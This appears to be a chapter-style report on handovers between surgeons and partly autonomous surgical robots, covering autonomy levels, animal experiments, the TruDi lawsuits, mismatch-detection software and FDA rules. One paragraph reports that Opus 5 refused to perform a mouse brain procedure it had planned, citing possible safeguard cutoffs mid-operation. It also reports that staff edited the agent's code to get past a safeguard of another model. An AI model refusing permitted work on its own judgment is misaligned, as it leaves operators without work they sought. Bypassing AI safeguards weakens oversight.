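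In the calculation with two plans, suppose a safe stop raises the value of plan A from 0.3 to 0.6 if the partner fails. Plan A's average value is then 0.6 + 0.3 × *p*, and plan A needs a success rate of only 50% to match plan B. The AI that assumed 95% when the true rate was 50% would still choose plan A, but it would now average 0.75, the same as with plan B, and lose nothing by its mistake.

The benefit depends on how safe the stop is. If the car can't change lanes by itself during the manoeuvre, it has to stop in its current lane, where another vehicle could hit it. The regulation also allows for the possibility that the car may be unable to meet all the requirements after a severe failure. The regulation sets conditions for approval and provides no data on how many crashes the manoeuvre prevents.

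Some tasks have no comparable way to stop. An aircraft can't pull over, and a surgical robot may hand control back to a surgeon in the middle of an operation. Designers can instead limit what the automation can do before a person has to intervene. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing developed a software update that added layers of protection to MCAS, so that safety would depend less on how quickly pilots recognised the fault.

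## AI partners in the operating room

With most surgical robots, the surgeon stays in control throughout the operation. The best-known system, the da Vinci, reproduces the hand movements of a surgeon who sits at a console away from the patient. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci operations in 2025. A robot like this makes no choices that depend on what the surgeon can see or do. But some newer machines interpret images, plan cuts or carry out part of an operation, and they rely on the surgeon to check their output or take over when they fail.

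### From navigation to robots that cut

Surgeons already use AI for navigation, which shows an instrument's position relative to a scan of the patient's body. Eydis (July 2026) reported in *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised a system for keyhole joint surgery. The system builds a 3D model of the joint from an MRI or CT scan and overlays it on the live video.

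Other software labels what the camera shows. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes a product that annotates the video of an operation and emails it to the surgeon five minutes after the operation ends. Research models mark where cutting is safe or dangerous, or recognise the phase of an operation and predict the next step. According to the article, surgical AI has had limited impact so far, partly because developers have typically trained the models on only dozens of cases.

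A five-level scale describes how much a surgical robot does by itself. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied it to the 49 robots they found in FDA records from 2015 to 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
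| 3. Conditional autonomy | Also generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs whole procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without human involvement | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. *Surgery 4.0* places bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine removes the tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. A single number doesn't show who does what, so a technical report on medical equipment divides autonomy into four functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists them as generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result.

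In bone milling, the software generates the plan and the robot executes it, while the surgeon verifies their work by selecting the plan and monitoring the cutting. Lee and colleagues note that robots at levels 2 and 3 manage risk by requiring the surgeon to decide which automated actions the robot should carry out. They doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots. The safeguard works only if the surgeon can recognise a bad plan, or a good plan going wrong, in the time available.

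### The most autonomous demonstrations

In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot, SRT-H, had carried out part of a gallbladder removal by itself, using animal tissue outside the body. According to HuffPost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο*, a Greek article on autonomous surgery, this part involved 17 actions, and the robot succeeded in all eight trials. Eight successes do not rule out a fairly high failure rate. A robot that fails one time in ten would still have a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

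Yee and colleagues moved to living animals in 2026. They recorded surgeons removing the appendix from rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments, trained a program on 849 of these recordings, and had it operate on four other live rabbits with two robot arms. It completed the operation in three of them, including the final cut with an electric current. The runs took 14.7 to 34.2 seconds. The surgeon placed the instruments beforehand and could take over at any moment, but did not touch them during these runs. All four animals survived the week of observation.

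The surgeon also had to press a key to tell the robot which phase the operation had reached. The program uses only the last 0.2 seconds of input, so it can't determine whether to approach the appendix, lift it, approach the cutting point or cut. The researchers had built software to recognise these four phases from video, but it agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of the steps, about as often as choosing a phase at random.

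Few experiments measure missing common ground between a surgeon and a machine so directly. Without the keypresses, the machine's reading of the state of the work would have differed from the surgeon's most of the time. Earlier simulations of a similar program suggest that this would have made the robot fail more often. The simulated robot reached the site and closed its instrument on the tissue in 81% of attempts when it was given the correct phase, but in 25% when it relied on one version of the recognition software.

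In the shortest run, the solution required the surgeon to mark three phase changes in under 15 seconds while watching both instruments. The surgeon managed this, but a design that relies on surgeons doing so throughout an hour-long operation would need evidence that they can keep it up.

In the fourth rabbit, the problem arose when the surgeon handed control to the robot. The joints of the robot's left arm were in an awkward configuration, and a safety mechanism stopped the arm before it could act. The surgeon finished the operation by hand. Even in two of the successful cases, only four of the six measurements the surgeon checked at the handover were within the range of the training recordings.

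One company claims to have given an AI model more autonomy in choosing a treatment. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent used to perform controversial brain surgery on a mouse* reports that Exin Therapeutics gave Anthropic's Sonnet model a list of 19 gene therapies and control of a motorised surgical rig. The model chose a therapy for epilepsy, the dose and the brain region, and then directed the injection. A veterinarian opened the skull, and every irreversible step needed approval. People had to change the agent's code during the operation because they could not bypass one of its safeguards.

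The company's chief executive says the mouse recovered, but this is the company's own claim about one animal. The account also leaves out what the person giving approval could check. A veterinarian can probably judge whether a needle is safely positioned more easily than whether the model has chosen the right gene therapy.

Another Anthropic model, Opus 5, planned the procedure on paper but refused to perform it. It explained that safeguards on its output might cut it off while a needle was in the patient's brain. The people in the room would then have to take over without warning and work out what the model had been about to do.

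Some striking demonstrations don't involve autonomy. In 2026, surgeons removed the gallbladders of two live pigs using humanoid robots that they controlled throughout, Cockerill (2026) reports in *World First*. The surgeons' time at the controls fell from 56 minutes in the first operation to 32 in the second, and neither operation required a switch to conventional surgery, according to *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026). These robots would be at level 1 on the five-level scale.

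Success on one surface may also be a poor guide to success on another. In *SurgVIL* (2026), one program succeeded at a needle task in 17 of 20 attempts on a practice pad but only 1 of 20 on chicken breast with fake blood. It did just as badly on pig liver and gallbladder, so the blood can't be the only explanation. A version of the program trained differently succeeded 18 times on the pad, 13 on the pig tissue and 8 on the chicken. A robot may therefore be least able to interpret the scene when it most needs to explain it to a surgeon.

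### When the surgeon leaves the table

In open surgery, usually only the surgeon and the assistants can see the operation directly. In keyhole surgery, cameras showed everyone the same image, which gave nurses and assistants more to do. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* explains that robots changed the arrangement again by moving the surgeon from the bedside to a console. The effect on the team is greatest with closed consoles like the da Vinci's, where the surgeon looks into a viewer.

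The team keeps the shared image but loses some of the signs that people use to coordinate. A scrub nurse, who passes the instruments, learns to anticipate each surgeon, partly from unspoken cues. At the bedside, a glance or an outstretched hand can replace a request. A surgeon at a closed console may have to ask aloud and wait for a spoken answer, because the surgeon and nurse cannot see each other nod. This makes evidence of acceptance, which grounding depends on, harder to get.

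The surgeon may also lack information that the rest of the team has. An assistant at the bedside can see two robot arms about to collide outside the patient, while the surgeon's camera shows only the instrument tips inside. The article warns that surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-makers sometimes ignore colleagues' concerns, with catastrophic results. An AI system could give more of the team access to information, but the article predicts that this would also create confusion about who is in charge.

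The evidence here is mostly descriptive. In *Human-robot collaboration in surgery at the nexus of knowledge, agency, and ownership*, Merdin-Uygur, Öztürkcan and colleagues (2025) interviewed eleven healthcare professionals from different surgical roles because they saw gaps in research on how knowledge, agency and ownership shape work with robots. Interviews on this scale can show how roles change, but they can't establish how often a console causes a misunderstanding or whether patients are harmed as a result.

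### A hypothetical handover during bleeding

In a hypothetical case, a partly autonomous robot is separating a gallbladder from the liver while a surgeon supervises from a console. The left instrument pulls the gallbladder aside, and the right one cuts with an electric current. A small artery starts to bleed. The robot detects the blood, stops cutting, sounds an alarm and returns control to the surgeon.

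At that moment, the robot's behaviour relies on several assumptions, whether or not its software represents them explicitly.

| What the robot assumes about the surgeon | How this could be wrong | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Can see where the blood is coming from | Blood covers the lens, or has pooled over the artery | The surgeon marks the source on the screen before the robot lets go |
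| Knows what the left instrument is holding | The robot changed its grip two seconds earlier, while the surgeon was watching the right instrument | The robot announces the last change, and the surgeon repeats it |
| Knows whether the cutting current is available | The robot switched it off, but the surgeon expects the pedal to work | The display shows the state of the current beside the instrument |
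| Can move both arms immediately | The surgeon's hands are off the controls, or an arm is near the limit of its joints | The robot tests whether each arm can move in the necessary directions |
| Has an assistant ready with suction | The assistant heard the alarm but does not know what caused it | The assistant confirms before the robot withdraws |

The first row concerns perceiving, the next two concern common ground and the last two concern doing. If each assumption were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right only 59% of the time. In practice, the errors would probably not be independent. Heavy bleeding could cover the lens, distract the assistant and rush the surgeon all at once, so an operation would tend to have either no errors or several.

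Suppose the surgeon takes the controls two seconds after the alarm. As with drivers, a quick response doesn't mean the surgeon understands the situation. If the surgeon believes the left instrument is holding only the gallbladder, but the robot has just used it to press on the artery, the surgeon's first movement could take pressure off the artery and make the bleeding worse.

Takeover times from driving can't fill in the missing numbers, because taking over a car is a different task from finding a bleeding artery through a camera. The rabbit experiment doesn't provide a figure either, since the surgeon never had to take over during the three completed runs. Its fourth case supports one row of the table by showing that an arm's position at a handover can stop the new controller from acting. A surgeon taking over from a robot could have the same problem.

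The robot can't safely stop and wait for the surgeon, as a car can for its driver, because the artery would keep bleeding. It would do better to keep pressing on the artery, if it can, until the surgeon confirms what each instrument is doing. Ten more seconds would then do little harm. The robot would still have to find the artery, and the needle tests are a reason for caution about how well it would do so in unfamiliar tissue.

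The robot could also keep part of the job. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of autonomous surgical assistants, includes a study in which automatic detection and suction of blood reduced users' reported workload. In another study, with a simulated robot, teams completed the task every time, and collisions were less frequent when people controlled the grippers and AI controlled the cutting current. If the robot cleared the blood while the surgeon dealt with the artery, the surgeon would have less to take over. But both would be working in the same small space, and the surgeon would need to predict where the suction tube was going.

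### The TruDi navigation system

Reports about a navigation system for sinus surgery have drawn attention to what happens when a surgeon relies on a display. The system, called the TruDi Navigation System, shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. The AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

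Reuters investigated the system in a February 2026 article, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In the device's first three or so years on the market, before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.

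These figures do not establish that the AI caused the injuries. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail and that several may describe the same incident. Reuters also doesn't say how often surgeons used the system. Reports rose from 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly nine times as many, but if surgeons had used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would not have changed. Greater attention to AI could also have encouraged people to file reports. Tom's Hardware nevertheless says malfunctions increased more than twelvefold, and wrongly attributes the increase to language models.

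Two patients have sued in Texas after sinuplasties by the same surgeon. In a sinuplasty, the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot, and that she had a stroke. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of reported harms, lists her case as an allegation. Donna Fernihough had her operation in May 2023. Her lawsuit also alleges damage to a carotid artery and says she had a stroke the same day.

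Fernihough's lawsuit also claims that the surgeon had warned Acclarent about unresolved problems, and that the company had aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave such a warning, and a court order prevented its reporters from seeing the supporting material. The surgeon had been a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the ongoing litigation.

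Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any alleged injuries. Reuters could not independently verify the patients' claims.

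The case still raises the question of how a surgeon can check a display. Surgeons use navigation because they can't see the structures behind the bone, so they also can't check by looking whether the navigation is right. They can touch a visible landmark with an instrument and check that the display shows it in the right place, but the display could still be wrong two centimetres further in. According to a court filing, Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, nothing he saw or felt had contradicted the display.

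The lawsuits allege that the system was wrong about the position of the instruments. They do not concern its assumptions about the surgeon, so none of this shows an AI overrating a surgeon. TruDi's designers would have overrated surgeons if they had expected them to notice such an error, but the public material does not show what the designers expected.

### Detecting a mismatch before it does harm

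Some researchers want software to watch an operation and warn the team when its members misunderstand each other. They describe the aim as detecting misaligned *mental models*, meaning each person's understanding of the task and the plan.

*Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) includes a simulation based on a documented error. During heart surgery, patients receive heparin to stop their blood from clotting, and later protamine to reverse its effect. Heparin goes in all at once, but protamine has to go in gradually because it can cause a life-threatening reaction. A trainee anaesthetist gave the whole dose of protamine at once despite supervision. A sterile drape separates the trainee from the surgeon, who therefore can't see the mistake.

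The program uses Bayes' rule to infer each team member's understanding from their actions, just as the robots used it to infer a goal. Seo and colleagues assume that a trainee who understands the plan tends to communicate more.

A trainee's silence can be evidence that they do not understand the plan, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a trainee who understands the plan speaks at 40% of steps, one who does not speaks at 20%, and the two cases are equally likely at first. The probability of five silent steps in a row is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, for a trainee who understands and 0.8⁵, or 32.8%, for one who does not. After five silent steps, the chance that the trainee does not understand is therefore 32.8 ÷ (32.8 + 7.8), or about 81%.

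The researchers generated 300 simulated operations, and the trainee had the wrong plan in 155 of them. The program detected 119 of these 155 misunderstandings (76.8%) when the surgeon asked for protamine, before any mistake could occur. Its overall accuracy was 66.3%. If this figure covers the same 300 operations, the program also gave about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations where the team agreed.

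Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less important when lives are at stake. But misunderstandings about protamine should be far rarer in a hospital than in the simulation. If they occurred in 10 of every 1,000 operations and the error rates stayed the same, the program would give about 8 correct warnings and 444 false ones. A team that received about 55 false warnings for each correct one would probably start to ignore all of them, much as people stop reading permission requests.

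In a second simulation, a nurse outside the sterile area had to fetch either sutures or a scalpel. The program's input showed that a colleague had requested an item but not which one. Five steps after the request, the program detected 75.9% of the misunderstandings. With the complete record it detected 98.5%, but by then the nurse might already have brought the wrong item.

These conditions were close to ideal because the program knew the rules the simulated people followed. Real trainees may be quiet because they are shy or busy. Seo and colleagues were working on ways to learn people's habits from data and planned to move to a simulated operating room.

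A later study, *Evaluation of Large Language Models to Detect Team Mental Model Misalignments* (Dias, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2025), tested language models on dialogue instead of actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 24 conversations between a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine. Half were meant to contain a misunderstanding. The researchers removed four conversations that experts in heart surgery rated as unrealistic and another on which the experts disagreed with the model.

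Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both classified all 19 remaining conversations correctly, but the test was easy. One of the models had written the conversations, and the researchers had removed the only conversation on which that model and the experts disagreed. The experts considered only five of the original 24 very realistic. A real misunderstanding may also be impossible to detect from the words alone, as when the surgeon takes "protamine going in" to mean a gradual dose and the trainee takes it to mean a single one.

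The models did much worse at judging how serious a misunderstanding was. In the nine conversations that contained one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right level of severity three times and GPT-4o five times. Guessing among the three levels would be right three times on average. Dias and colleagues suggest that such a system could call for a safety pause when it detects a serious misunderstanding, but this would depend on judging severity, which the models did least reliably.

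Both studies concern misunderstandings between people. A program that detects when a surgeon has misunderstood a robot would need to compare the surgeon's understanding with the robot's actual state, which the robot can report exactly. It might then detect that the surgeon is pressing a pedal for a current that the robot has switched off. Detecting that the robot has misjudged the surgeon is harder, because the program would need a more accurate estimate of the surgeon's abilities than the robot has.

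### Briefings, read-back and displays

Surgical teams already have ways to establish common ground. Professional bodies now require briefings, structured handovers and standard checklists, which include a pause before the operation begins. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* reports that teams with poor, unstructured communication have higher rates of complications and death after surgery. This is a correlation, and hard cases could make both communication and results worse. The finding also concerns teams of people, so it isn't direct evidence about briefings on how a robot will behave.

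A briefing could still settle in advance much of what the surgeon in the bleeding example had to work out under pressure. The team could agree that if bleeding starts, the robot will keep hold of the gallbladder, the current will be switched off, and the assistant will bring suction without being asked. This works for foreseeable events, but the team can't learn from a briefing which instrument moved last.

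*Read-back*, in which the listener repeats an instruction so that the speaker can correct it, helps with information that changes during the operation. In the protamine case, repeating "giving protamine" would not show which plan the listener had in mind. The listener would have to say something like "test dose first, then a quarter at a time," which fits only the correct plan. A robot could ask for a similarly specific answer before it lets go of an artery, provided the check is worth the few seconds it takes.

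Displays can provide information without requiring an answer, and each member of the team needs different information. The surgeon needs to know what each instrument is holding, the anaesthetist needs an estimate of the blood loss, and the scrub nurse needs to know which instrument comes next. The article proposes that AI could also tell the whole team which phase the operation has reached, so that they can prepare together. This would help if the software were right, but the phase recognition in the rabbit experiment was wrong about three quarters of the time, and a shared display would have shown those mistakes to everyone in the room.

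### What regulators ask for

Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 robots had reached the market through the FDA's usual route, 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not centre on how well a surgeon and a machine work together. The other five robots went through a route for new types of device. The researchers found clinical testing data for only 19 of the robots, including all three at level 3 and three of the four at level 2, so such data were more common for the more autonomous robots.

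Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that surgeons directly and continuously control every device it has cleared. On this view, the surgeon is entirely responsible for safety. That fits a da Vinci, but it poorly describes a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches a monitor. Manufacturers can also add autonomy through a series of small changes, with each version similar enough to the previous one to count as equivalent. Lee and colleagues recommend benchmarks for each level of autonomy that account for how people and robots interact.

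Reuters reports that the FDA does not require tests on patients for most AI-enabled devices, and that manufacturers can instead cite earlier devices that have no AI. Showing that a new navigation system is equivalent to an older one would not show whether surgeons notice when the new one is wrong. To find out, a manufacturer could give surgeons a simulated operation in which the display shows an instrument in the wrong place, then measure how many notice and how far the instrument moves before they do. A test of handovers could simulate bleeding together with the alarms that would accompany it, as the NTSB recommended for cockpit faults after the 737 MAX crashes.

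Problems often appear soon after authorisation. Reuters cites a 2025 research letter that linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices the FDA authorised under similar rules. One FDA unit that assesses AI devices lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists early in 2025, according to current and former employees. The health department says that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting specialists.
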